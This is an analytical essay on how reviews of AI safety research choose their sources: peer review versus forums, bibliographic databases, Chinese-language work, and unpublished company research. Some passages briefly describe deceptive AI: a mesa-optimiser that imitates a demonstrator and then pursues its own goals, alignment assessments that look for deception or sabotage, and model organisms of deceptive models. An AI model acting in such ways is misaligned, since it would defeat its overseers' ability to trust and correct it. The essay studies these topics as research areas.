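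The search took place less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and peer review delays publication, so the review mostly describes the field before large language models dominated it. That makes it a weak guide to what safety researchers work on in 2026.

The review shows that AI safety research includes a great deal besides existential risk. Its sample is skewed, but it contains hundreds of papers on other problems, which is enough to show that people work on them. The review cannot show what share of safety research is practical, because its search terms and choice of databases both favoured practical work.

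Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge most of this. They say that the review describes the literature as it stood on a single day, that they may have missed important contributions by leaving out most preprints, and that adding their own keywords to papers introduced some bias. They name LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as central platforms they did not cover, and say a comprehensive analysis would include them. They did add preprints in their 2026 comparison of safety and ethics papers. But the Tech Policy Press article mentions none of these limits on sources and refers to "383 peer-reviewed papers", although some of the papers found through citations were preprints. Policymakers who read only the article would have had no reason to suspect that the proportions depended on where the researchers looked.

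### The case for the rule

Peer review provides some quality control that does not depend on the people writing the overview, which helps when they can't judge every subfield themselves. If they include forum posts, they have to decide which ones are sound, and few people are qualified to do that for both neural network verification and decision theory.

A database search is also easier to reproduce. Anyone with a subscription can rerun Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's query, whereas nobody can repeat Arb Research's year of unsystematic reading on Twitter. The later steps of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review are harder to reproduce than the query because they involved judgement. Another team might start from different influential papers, or disagree about whether a paper's motivation includes a "clear need" for safe AI. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh promised to publish their annotated list of papers, which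 would let others check those decisions.

The best argument for the rule in this case is that it corrected a picture based largely on forums. Someone who learned about AI safety from the Alignment Forum might never come across the engineers who prove that a learning controller will stay within its limits. They publish in their own journals and rarely post on LessWrong, so Web of Science is a much better place than the forums to find their results.

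### A safety paper without the word "mesa"

Some safety research passes peer review but becomes hard to recognise as safety research in the process. One example is *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which studies an AI system, the imitator, that learns by copying a demonstrator, such as a person. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of how the demonstrator behaves. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator for help.

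Suppose two models are still plausible. One gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator takes A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. Now suppose one model is corrupt and gives a high probability to a harmful action that the demonstrator would never take. If the other model gives that action a probability of zero, the imitator will not take it. As evidence rules out bad models, the remaining ones differ less and the imitator asks for less help. The guarantee depends on the true model being in the plausible set from the start.

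A forum post about the same work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, explains why this matters for safety. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained for. A mesa-optimiser is a system that arises inside a model during training and pursues its own goals. It might predict the demonstrator correctly for a while and then steer events towards something else. According to the post, the construction limits how much a mesa-optimiser could accomplish.

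The paper never uses the word "mesa". It presents its contributions as the first formal results for an imitator in a setting that does not reset, and the first finite error bounds for an agent in general environments. A reviewer who read only the paper could reasonably take it for ordinary learning theory and exclude it for lacking a safety motive.

One writer who reviewed the year's research for donors called this a good example of the problems with academic publishing, and suspected that the peer reviewers were responsible. But in the acknowledgements, the team thanks Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, for encouraging them to write a paper on imitation learning, which suggests that they may have chosen the framing themselves to reach a wider audience. Either way, an overview limited to peer-reviewed work would include the paper's proofs but miss the motive, which is in the post.

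The post is also an imperfect guide. Its title describes the result as a formal *solution*, but according to its text, eliminating mesa-optimisers in practice may not be easy. A reader who relied on the title alone would overrate the result, an error about as large as missing its point by reading only the paper.

### Two attempts to cover both literatures

Other researchers had already tried to index papers and forum posts together. Two of them announced the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2020. It covers research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly.

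The compilers did not require peer review, and anything a preprint server would accept met their quality threshold. They included blog and forum posts only if the posts had become notable in the community. They were stricter about relevance, requiring that a paper be motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well, whether or not that motivation was stated. They excluded papers that people would probably have written without that concern. They generally left out work on self-driving cars but included the foundations of decision theory.

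The compilers aimed for complete coverage only of research in traditional formats, such as papers and reports, that 17 safety organisations had produced since 2016. About 360 items fit that description. Another 570 or so were older, came from elsewhere or appeared in other formats. The compilers recorded each item's format and origin, so they could count technical safety research under different source rules.

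| Technical safety research counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional formats, safety organisations only | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Traditional formats, all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With blog and forum posts | 125 | 161 | +29% |

The field appears to have shrunk by a third or grown by more than a quarter, depending on which sources are counted. The compilers could not explain the drop and warned against reading much into these numbers. Their coverage of posts was haphazard, a post usually contains less research than a paper, and they had had less time to find papers from 2020. The table is therefore poor evidence that researchers were moving from papers to posts, but it shows how easily the choice of sources can reverse a trend.

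The relevance test also caused problems. In the comments, a machine learning researcher pointed out that the database included AugMix, a paper on robustness by Dan Hendrycks and others, but not a paper on how well image classifiers perform on corrupted images, which had the same first author and publication year and four times as many citations. The main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the 17 organisations. One of the compilers agreed that the database favoured safety organisations, especially small ones, which tended to answer emails. The compiler added the missing paper but expected to drop it later, because people would probably have done such work without any concern about transformative AI.

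Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, list the same benchmark as one of two representative contributions in their largest category. Peer review doesn't explain why the paper is central to the field under their rules but barely eligible under the other set.

The commenter also argued that judging papers by their motivation can penalise a topic for attracting researchers. If a small theoretical group had worked on verifying neural networks and attracted little attention, its papers would probably have qualified. But early papers on verification drew in many academics, which made the topic look like ordinary machine learning. The compiler replied that consistency would mean excluding the hypothetical papers too. Judging importance would have been better, but the compilers were not experts and could not recognise an important paper from its abstract.

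For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues started from this database and added papers from other bibliographies. They compared 2,138 Alignment Forum posts with 707 arXiv papers. A language model converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and a standard algorithm used these lists to sort the texts into five clusters. After skimming the texts, the team named the clusters agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment (which includes work on language models), AI governance and value alignment.

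Most of the foundations cluster was on the Alignment Forum. In *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, their LessWrong summary of the study, Kirchner and colleagues say that this cluster contains most of the field's seminal work. They also describe it as insular, poorly connected to applied research and dependent on comparatively few people. A rule that excludes forum posts would therefore remove most of the foundations cluster while keeping much of the applied work.

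Two features of the method may exaggerate this pattern. First, forum posts and papers differ in format, and the team acknowledges that this affects the numbers used to form the clusters. The algorithm may therefore have grouped texts partly by style, which would help explain why one cluster comes mostly from the forum. Second, the team inherited the database's rule about motivation, so their starting collection was less neutral than the word "unsupervised" might suggest.

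The researchers caught a more serious problem themselves. Their data initially showed the number of arXiv papers falling in recent years, but only because the bibliographies they had used dated from 2020 or earlier. To find newer papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers that alignment researchers cite, and applied it to arXiv's AI section. With the new papers included, output on arXiv was also rising rapidly. Some of these papers fell between the foundations and agent alignment clusters, so gaps in the original collection had made foundations research look more isolated than it was.

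### What forums add, and how far to trust them

Besides theory, forums carry results that are awkward to publish elsewhere. Arb Research's list of Google DeepMind outputs for 2025 includes a progress update that reports negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, and the team's decision to give them lower priority. The update is useful to anyone about to start a similar project, and a formal paper might have taken many months to reach them.

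But an overview built around forums has the opposite bias to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's. It gives most space to the questions that interest one community, and post counts give extra weight to people who write often. In Kirchner and colleagues' data, six researchers had more than 60 articles each. Forum-based reviews can also overstate theory's share of the field, since a theorist may spread one line of thought over ten posts while an engineer puts a year's work into a single paper.

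No one seems to have measured how often forum posts are wrong compared with peer-reviewed safety papers, so most of what is known about their quality comes from experienced users. The Alignment Forum's founders hoped that online discussion would provide faster and more comprehensive peer review than a journal could. *An Alignment Journal*, a 2026 proposal for a new peer-reviewed journal, acknowledges that some online work attracts deep scrutiny, but says that feedback is extremely uneven and that all but the most popular work often goes without deep expert review.

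The proposal's organisers also criticise the alternatives, describing traditional journals as slow and often unfamiliar with alignment, and reviewers at machine learning conferences as rushed and weakly motivated. They have an obvious interest in finding fault with existing venues, but if they are even partly right, peer review guarantees less than people who adopt a peer-review-only rule assume. They say that conventional review reduces hours of expert work to a decision to accept or reject. They plan to pay reviewers and have one of them write a public abstract for each accepted paper, describing its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. These abstracts would give people compiling an overview much more information than the fact of publication does.

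The journal has begun inviting selected submissions, and its organisers planned to open it to everyone in October 2026. Jess Riedel, one of the two compilers of the 2020 database, is a managing editor. According to *The Alignment Journal*, which sets out the journal's scope, the editors particularly welcome decision theory, game theory and agent foundations, so some work that now appears only on forums may soon be published in a peer-reviewed journal. They want papers whose claims would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They will normally reject benchmark papers without review, along with papers on attacks and defences that do not engage with theory. For now, they are unlikely to consider papers on ethics or governance.

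An overview based on this journal would therefore look very different from *AI Safety for Everyone*, although both would rely on peer review. The corrupted-pictures benchmark that represents Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's largest category would probably not reach the journal's reviewers. The journal also requires authors to post a preprint before they submit, so overviews that include preprints can find the work early. A search like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's will find it only if Web of Science or Scopus indexes the journal.

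## How well do English-language overviews cover Chinese and other non-English research?

*AI Safety for Everyone* searched Web of Science and Scopus using English terms, and both databases overrepresent publications in English. Reviews based on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have a similar limitation, because people write in English there. China is the largest source of research affected by these limitations, and the only one for which there is much evidence.

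"Chinese AI safety research" can mean English-language papers by researchers in China, papers written in Chinese, or documents from Chinese companies and government bodies. English-language papers are the easiest to find, since many are on arXiv. Papers in Chinese are harder to find because Western indexes leave out a significant part of China's scientific literature, according to *Chinese Sci-Tech Journal Databases* (2021), a guide for librarians. Company and government documents can be as technical as papers, but an overview that covers only papers will miss them. For example, a Chinese standards body published a 90-page report on AI agents that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards (summarised in English in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

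Two organisations have tried to count this research. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory uses a classifier to label articles in a very large collection and publishes the results by country on its *AI safety* page. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, keeps a database of Chinese papers and writes reports on the country's safety work. Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes it as focused on AI safety and governance.

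| Overview | English papers by authors in China | Papers in Chinese | Company and government documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow Review, 2025 | Those that match its search phrases, come from its list of researchers or circulate on sites its team reads | Almost none | Very few |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Those in Web of Science or Scopus by November 2023 | Only where the index supplies matching English text | Almost none |
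| Emerging Technology Observatory | Most, under a broad definition | Only those with an English title or abstract, in journals it can access | Almost none |
| Concordia AI | Those about frontier models | Few, if any, among the papers it highlights | Many, in its chapters on policy and companies |

### The Shallow Review's paragraph on China

In the 2025 Shallow Review, Arb Research give China one six-sentence paragraph, in the section on AI companies. They write that Chinese companies often don't use even ordinary safeguards to make their models safe, and that they release the weights as soon as training finishes. The companies mostly keep their data private and are short of computing power, and Arb see informal reasons to doubt their capabilities. Only the last sentence covers academic safety research, which Arb describe as growing. They list no outputs under this heading, compared with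 13 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic.

The paragraph probably understates the review's coverage, because Arb sort papers by agenda rather than by country. A jailbreak paper from Tsinghua University, for example, would appear under red-teaming. Arb's data is public, but nobody seems to have counted the affiliations across all 800 or so links. Still, a reader who wants to know who works on AI safety in China will not find any group or university named in the paragraph.

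Some evidence supports the remarks about companies. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch.

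Companies may test their models privately, however, and Chinese regulations require some testing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports that developers registered 238 public chatbots and image generators with the government in 2024. To register, a developer must test its model against a bank of questions and give regulators access before deployment. The questions are mainly about political content, discrimination and commercial violations, so little of this testing would count as safety work under Arb's definition, though it is still some attempt at safety.

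Some companies may also have changed their behaviour since the review. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance.

### Concordia AI's counts

Concordia released its first report in October 2023, a document of about 160 pages that aimed to close a gap in international understanding, according to the summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. According to the spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia's database covers papers and preprints with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, but only if they study frontier models, which mainly means large models or models for scientific research. Concordia set this limit to keep the collection clearly defined, and acknowledges that it excludes many safety papers about smaller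 models.

| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 |
| The following six months | Nearly 15 |
| 2024 as a whole | 18 |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The last two figures come from Concordia's July 2026 report, as described in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Each covers a single month, which may be unusual, while the earlier figures are averages. If April 2026 was typical, output has roughly tripled since 2024.

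Concordia also counts "key" research groups. A group qualifies if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three papers in the database. There were 11 such groups in May 2024, 24 in December 2024 and 28 in the July 2026 report. Concordia suggests the increase during 2024 could mean more researchers are making frontier safety their main focus. The counting method could also explain part of the increase. If the three papers can date from any time since April 2023, groups had 13 months to qualify for the May list and about 20 for the December list.

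The rule about frontier models affects which topics seem popular. Interpretability made up a small share of the database in 2024, and Concordia says this is partly because much interpretability research uses smaller models. The small share therefore doesn't show that Chinese researchers neglect the topic.

It isn't always clear which groups count as Chinese. Concordia's 2024 list includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers were based in the United States.

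### The Observatory's country figures

The Observatory's definition is much wider. Its *Documentation* lists robustness, misspecified goals, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment as parts of AI safety, so a lot of AI ethics research counts. The figures below cover 2019 to 2024 and include only articles with English titles or abstracts. Each article counts for every country where an author's organisation is based. The last column is calculated from the Observatory's separate list of the most cited tenth of papers for each year.

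| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share of the country's articles that are highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 4.3% |

The Observatory's total for China averages about 94 articles a month over the six years. Concordia counted 18 a month in 2024, although output was much higher that year than in 2019. Most of the difference must come from definitions, since the Observatory includes work on bias, explainability and small models that Concordia leaves out.

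The totals are also estimates. Observatory staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to develop and test the classifier. Other researchers relabelled 256 of them and agreed with the original labels 75% of the time. About 73% of the articles that the classifier accepts meet the definition, and it finds about 80% of all the articles in the collection that do. These errors partly cancel out, so if the classifier is equally accurate for articles from China, the true number in the collection is about 6,772 × 0.731 / 0.798, or 6,200. This correction doesn't account for articles missing from the collection. The Observatory warns that many Chinese publications appear only in China-based journals that its sources don't include. Earlier versions of the collection covered these journals better, but the Observatory and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to them.

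Comparisons between releases are less reliable than comparisons within one. *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, of which 30% had American authors and 12% had authors at Chinese organisations. That is around 13,500 American articles, compared with 11,829 in the current table. The number should have risen, because the current period replaces 2018 with 2024, when the field was much larger. The most likely explanation is that the Observatory changed its data sources and its method for identifying organisations in October 2025. The American share of highly cited papers also fell from 58% in *The state of global AI safety research* to 44% in the next release and 30% in the current one, while China's went from 20% to 18% to 16%. At least part of the apparent American decline is probably due to the data.

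### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) points out that AI safety, AI security, cybersecurity and functional safety all share this root in Chinese, and proposes a separate word, *anbaoxing* (安保性), for security in technical writing. It gives the example of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute. The change is hard to express in Chinese because Chinese scholars usually translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*.

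A more recent example is the guidance that China's Ministry of State Security published in 2026 on using OpenClaw, an AI agent whose mascot is a lobster. *AI Safety in China #26* translates the guidance's title as the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The same Chinese word is translated as "security" in the ministry's name and "safe" in the manual's title.

Translators differ on whether to render the same Chinese word as "safety" or "security". Concordia writes "safety/security" where the meaning is ambiguous, as does Ding in *ChinAI #343*, a translation of a report by the state-affiliated think tank CAICT. Official translations also vary. In the official English version of a July 2024 document, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for systems to oversee AI "safety", but translations of some earlier documents had used "security", so English readers might see a change of policy even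 though the Chinese word had stayed the same. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, switches between the two words within its opening principles.

Translation can even change the order of words in a name. China launched its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the body's English name as the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the Chinese name puts development before *anquan* and calls the body a research network.

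The ambiguity affects what reviewers find. Concordia define safety as protection against the harmful consequences of AI systems, including accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the systems themselves from attack. So they leave out work on protecting model weights, training data and data centres, but keep work on robustness to hostile inputs and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. A search for the Chinese phrase for "AI safety" would return all of this work. Arb's arXiv search for "AI safety" could also miss a paper that translates the same phrase as "AI security". No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

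*Anquan* also covers control over what a model says. One official testing document lists content that violates "core socialist values" among the risks, alongside discrimination. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that important parts of the Chinese state's approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This complicates any definition based on reducing harm, because the same classifier can block political criticism and instructions for making a bomb. A reviewer who includes only one of these uses has to decide what counts as harm, which isn't a technical question.

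### The scope of overviews from China

Overviews by China-based teams tend to be broader than the Shallow Review in some respects. *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*, led by Peking University researchers, includes ethics and governance, which Arb mostly leaves out. Concordia's database has categories for alignment, robustness, monitoring and "systemic safety". The last includes deepfake detection, watermarking, and the misuse of AI in chemistry and biology, whereas Arb's scope rule excludes misuse.

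This isn't necessarily a distinctively Chinese view of the field, since Concordia based the categories on work by Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher. The database is also narrower than the Shallow Review in that it has no obvious place for agent foundations. A paper must study a frontier model, so pure theory is unlikely to qualify. Some Chinese scientists are interested in such theoretical questions. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, for instance, the computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed pursuing "provably safe AGI".

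### Why coverage is thin

Language is a good explanation for why an English-language review would miss Chinese-language papers and government documents, but not for why it would miss papers already in English. Every one of the Observatory's 6,772 articles has at least an English title or abstract. Reviewers who read only English may still not learn why researchers wrote them. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese sources, many of them speeches given in China and not promoted abroad. Posts on the Alignment Forum often explain the safety motive for a technical paper in English, but for Chinese researchers the equivalent discussion may be in a speech that a Western reviewer will never see.

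Networks probably matter more, because Arb's search depended heavily on people and forums that the team already followed, and Chinese researchers work mostly outside these networks. Of Concordia's 28 key groups in 2026, 20 are at universities. Nick Corvino, a writer cited by EconoTimes, argues that China has little philanthropic money and few full-time jobs for independent safety researchers. In Britain and America, independent researchers write many of the forum posts that Arb read. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits what the review contains.

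Expert reports have tried to build such connections. China nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Five of the 14 steering committee members listed in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) work at Chinese institutions, including Concordia. Involving these people makes it more likely that someone will notice important Chinese work, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone searched the Chinese-language literature.

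Differences in topic explain some of the gap. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranks loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it is unlikely in the near term. Loss of control is the main concern in much of the Shallow Review. But the research overlaps more than this ranking suggests. By 2024, Chinese groups were publishing on removing knowledge from models, attacks on AI agents, and aligning several agents at once, all of which are in Arb's list. A group at Tianjin University tested language models for power-seeking and self-awareness. Carnegie Endowment (2024) also found growing evidence, in papers, public statements and government documents, that China shares Western scientists' concern about extreme risks.

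Reviewers might also think that the work isn't relevant or good enough. The citation figures give little support to a general judgement that its quality is low. Chinese articles receive fewer citations on average than American ones, but almost the same proportion reach the top tenth, and Tsinghua has more highly cited safety articles than any other organisation. Citations are a crude measure, and the definition of safety is so broad that many of these articles are about bias or explainability, so the figures are weaker evidence about research on catastrophic risk. Concordia found that eight of the 11 groups it covered in 2024 had a leading researcher with a major honour, such as a best-paper nomination. It admits that these measures are incomplete and out of date, and an award for computer vision doesn't show that someone's safety research is good.

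Overviews may also have covered less Chinese safety research because there was less of it. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* gives Observatory figures for 2017 to 2021, when safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones. Concordia recorded growth after that period, and far more Chinese work was available for a review of 2025.

### Other languages

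No one seems to have published a count of AI safety papers in Japanese, Korean, German, French, Spanish, Russian or Arabic. The Observatory lists 931 articles from Japan, 1,159 from France and 2,588 from Germany, but these again have English titles or abstracts, so the counts measure publishing for an international audience and leave out what researchers write only for readers at home.

There could be a lot of non-English research. About 30% of the articles in the Observatory's whole collection, which covers every academic subject, have non-English titles. Japanese is the most common, with 5% of titles. The Observatory says that translating every title and abstract would cost too much, and its classifiers depend on English text. AI research is probably more concentrated in English than scholarship in general, so it would be a mistake to apply the 30% figure to AI safety.

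Scopus and Web of Science are also especially unlikely to include journals from sub-Saharan Africa, whatever their language. The *International AI Safety Report* has panel members nominated by Kenya, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, among others, who could point its writers to local research, but it is unknown how much of that research reached the report.

Language is also a subject of technical safety research. The Tianjin group has studied whether developers can control how a model's values carry over from one language to another. FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai, tests models against standard principles of harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. Concordia's database includes both. Comparable tests for Swahili or Bengali would help developers with users in Kenya or Bangladesh, but no overview records whether anyone has built them.

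## How do overviews deal with research that is never published?

Reviewers cannot find research by searching if it stays inside an organisation. An early example is research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley known for its work on agent foundations. In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

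### MIRI's reasons

Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, gave several reasons for the policy, including that MIRI was in a hurry and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. He compared these ideas to the physicist Michael Faraday's notebooks, which were much less useful to other people than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later drew from them.

Soares also worried that MIRI's insights might help people build more capable AI, and used two analogies to show why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, so that users know how large an error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so it would be best to publish a safety insight of that kind widely. Probability theory can't classify pictures by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning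 methods that can. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

This uncertainty also affected the research. MIRI's staff said they had avoided ideas that might be dangerous, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where nothing would be shared. These are self-reports from people who knew what the retreats were for, so they are only modest evidence that secrecy speeds up research.

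Soares expected substantial drawbacks from not publishing. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less feedback, and could do less to help researchers elsewhere. Other people might waste effort rediscovering its results. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their support.

### Can donors judge secret research?

The 2019 edition of the annual review for donors on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed the problem of unpublished research. The reviewer compared each organisation's output with its budget. MIRI's spending had risen from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019.

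The reviewer accepted that secrecy might be necessary and didn't want researchers to disclose dangerous ideas to get funding. But an organisation might also publish nothing because it has failed to produce anything publishable, because its staff enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or because they are doing something bad. The researchers were clearly intelligent, but that didn't rule out these explanations, since talented people have spent years on pointless work in isolation. Hiding the best research could also make the field look unproductive to potential recruits. The reviewer had donated to MIRI for many years but decided not to in 2019.

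One commenter found it funny that the reviewer worried both that MIRI had no good research and that it was hiding the field's best research. These worries are compatible, because an outsider doesn't know which is true and secrecy does harm either way. If the research is poor, donors waste their money, and if it is good, other researchers can't use it.

The same reader made a better point, that few people had checked MIRI's work even when it was public, and most of academia and industry had shown no interest. Another commenter answered that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had evaluated the work and made a substantial donation because it liked one paper. The first reader agreed, and recalled that the funder had thought the work "pretty terrible" before that paper. If this recollection is right, a major funder changed its mind because of one published result, which could not have happened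 if the result had been secret.

A researcher who had MIRI funding but published nearly everything suggested judging organisations by their public output, without disqualifying those that also do secret work. By this argument, secret research is like management overhead. If the public results justify the whole budget, a donor needn't know what the rest of the money bought. This rule is sensible for donors, but it doesn't help someone describe the field, because public output may not show which topics the secret work covers.

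MIRI has since moved towards policy and outreach, according to a commenter on its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

### Counting company papers

AI companies have further reasons not to publish. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out that some safety methods also make models more useful, so a paper about them can help competitors. Details of a defence may help attackers get past it, and some results could be used by foreign governments. Sometimes nobody wants to take the time to write a paper.

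Three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand, and searched arXiv for papers with particular terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They included research on large-scale misuse as well as accidents, but left out technical AI governance and work on systems already in use. They put each of the 80 papers into a single category.

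| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback, including RLHF and its successors | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs about behaviour | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (simple models built to show misbehaviour) | 1 | 1% |
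| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Control | 0 | 0% |

These figures are now history. Arb Research list 22 outputs on control for 2025 alone, although theirs come from all kinds of organisation.

The count of zero for multi-agent safety was misleading even in 2024, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among AI agents. The search missed work like this when, for example, the first author was at another institution or the title lacked the right keywords.

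The table may also reflect what companies are willing to publish. Delaney and colleagues say that interpretability research is relatively unproblematic to publish, but that some robustness research is safer to keep private. If the companies had published every interpretability project but only half of their robustness projects, the table's 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers would represent 19 and 20 projects.

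To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues considered whether reputation, regulation and usefulness gave companies reasons to do each kind of research. They expected little growth in research on model organisms, partly because publicly demonstrating a deceptive model could cause alarm or make a company more liable for later failures. But they noted that Anthropic researchers pioneered this research, so incentives are only a rough guide to what a particular company does.

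Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a larger count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, using papers from five companies and six American universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, they classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 of them from companies. They relied mainly on OpenAlex, an open research database that contains no Anthropic papers, and added material from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not from Meta's.

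Their data still lacked the citations for OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions. Including these citations, which they put at 13,000, would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters. One missing record can therefore considerably change a comparison between companies.

Counts of papers or citations are also poor measures of quality. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled a *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, planned to have safety researchers score each item, but dropped the plan because scorers would be hard to find. The list builds partly on Delaney and colleagues' data and focuses more on existential risk. Stein-Perlman admits that its inclusion decisions are inconsistent and that it mostly ignores collaborations with outside researchers.

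### Company publication policies

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and particularly steeply at DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

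Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Such a policy could affect red-teaming of other companies' models. But DeepMind's interpretability team did publish its disappointing findings on sparse autoencoders the same year.

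An embargo delays a company's papers but doesn't necessarily reduce how many eventually appear. In an annual review that ends in November, a paper that was ready in July but embargoed for six months would appear in the next edition. If research continued at a steady rate, the count would fall in the year the embargo began and then recover. A reviewer who compared only that year with the one before might wrongly conclude that the company was doing less research.

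Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes a WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over the issue. Because the report concerns economic research, it is only weak evidence about OpenAI's technical safety research.

In June 2026, The Information mentioned that frontier AI companies were generally publishing less of their research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, as developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Neither source measures safety research separately.

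*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and reports that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell notably. Companies may have become more secretive, or they may have started publishing their findings on their own websites instead of at conferences.

### System cards and company blogs

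System cards and research notes on company blogs can contain findings that never appear in a paper. A developer publishes a system card about a model, usually at release, to describe its abilities, safeguards and test results. Some system cards include an alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour such as deception or sabotage.

Overviews differ in how they treat blog posts and system cards. Strauss and colleagues count research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI but exclude system cards. Stein-Perlman's list includes research that is not in paper form. Arb Research focuses on papers and blog posts, and it is unclear whether it counts system cards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. It puts an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company published or that has mostly company authors.

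Delaney and colleagues counted anything a company called a paper. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about their study, a member of DeepMind's interpretability team said that the data missed about half of the team's output. The commenter listed five papers and two blog posts, and considered the posts comparable to Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", which the study had included. Adding all seven items would raise interpretability's share of the total from 24% to 30%.

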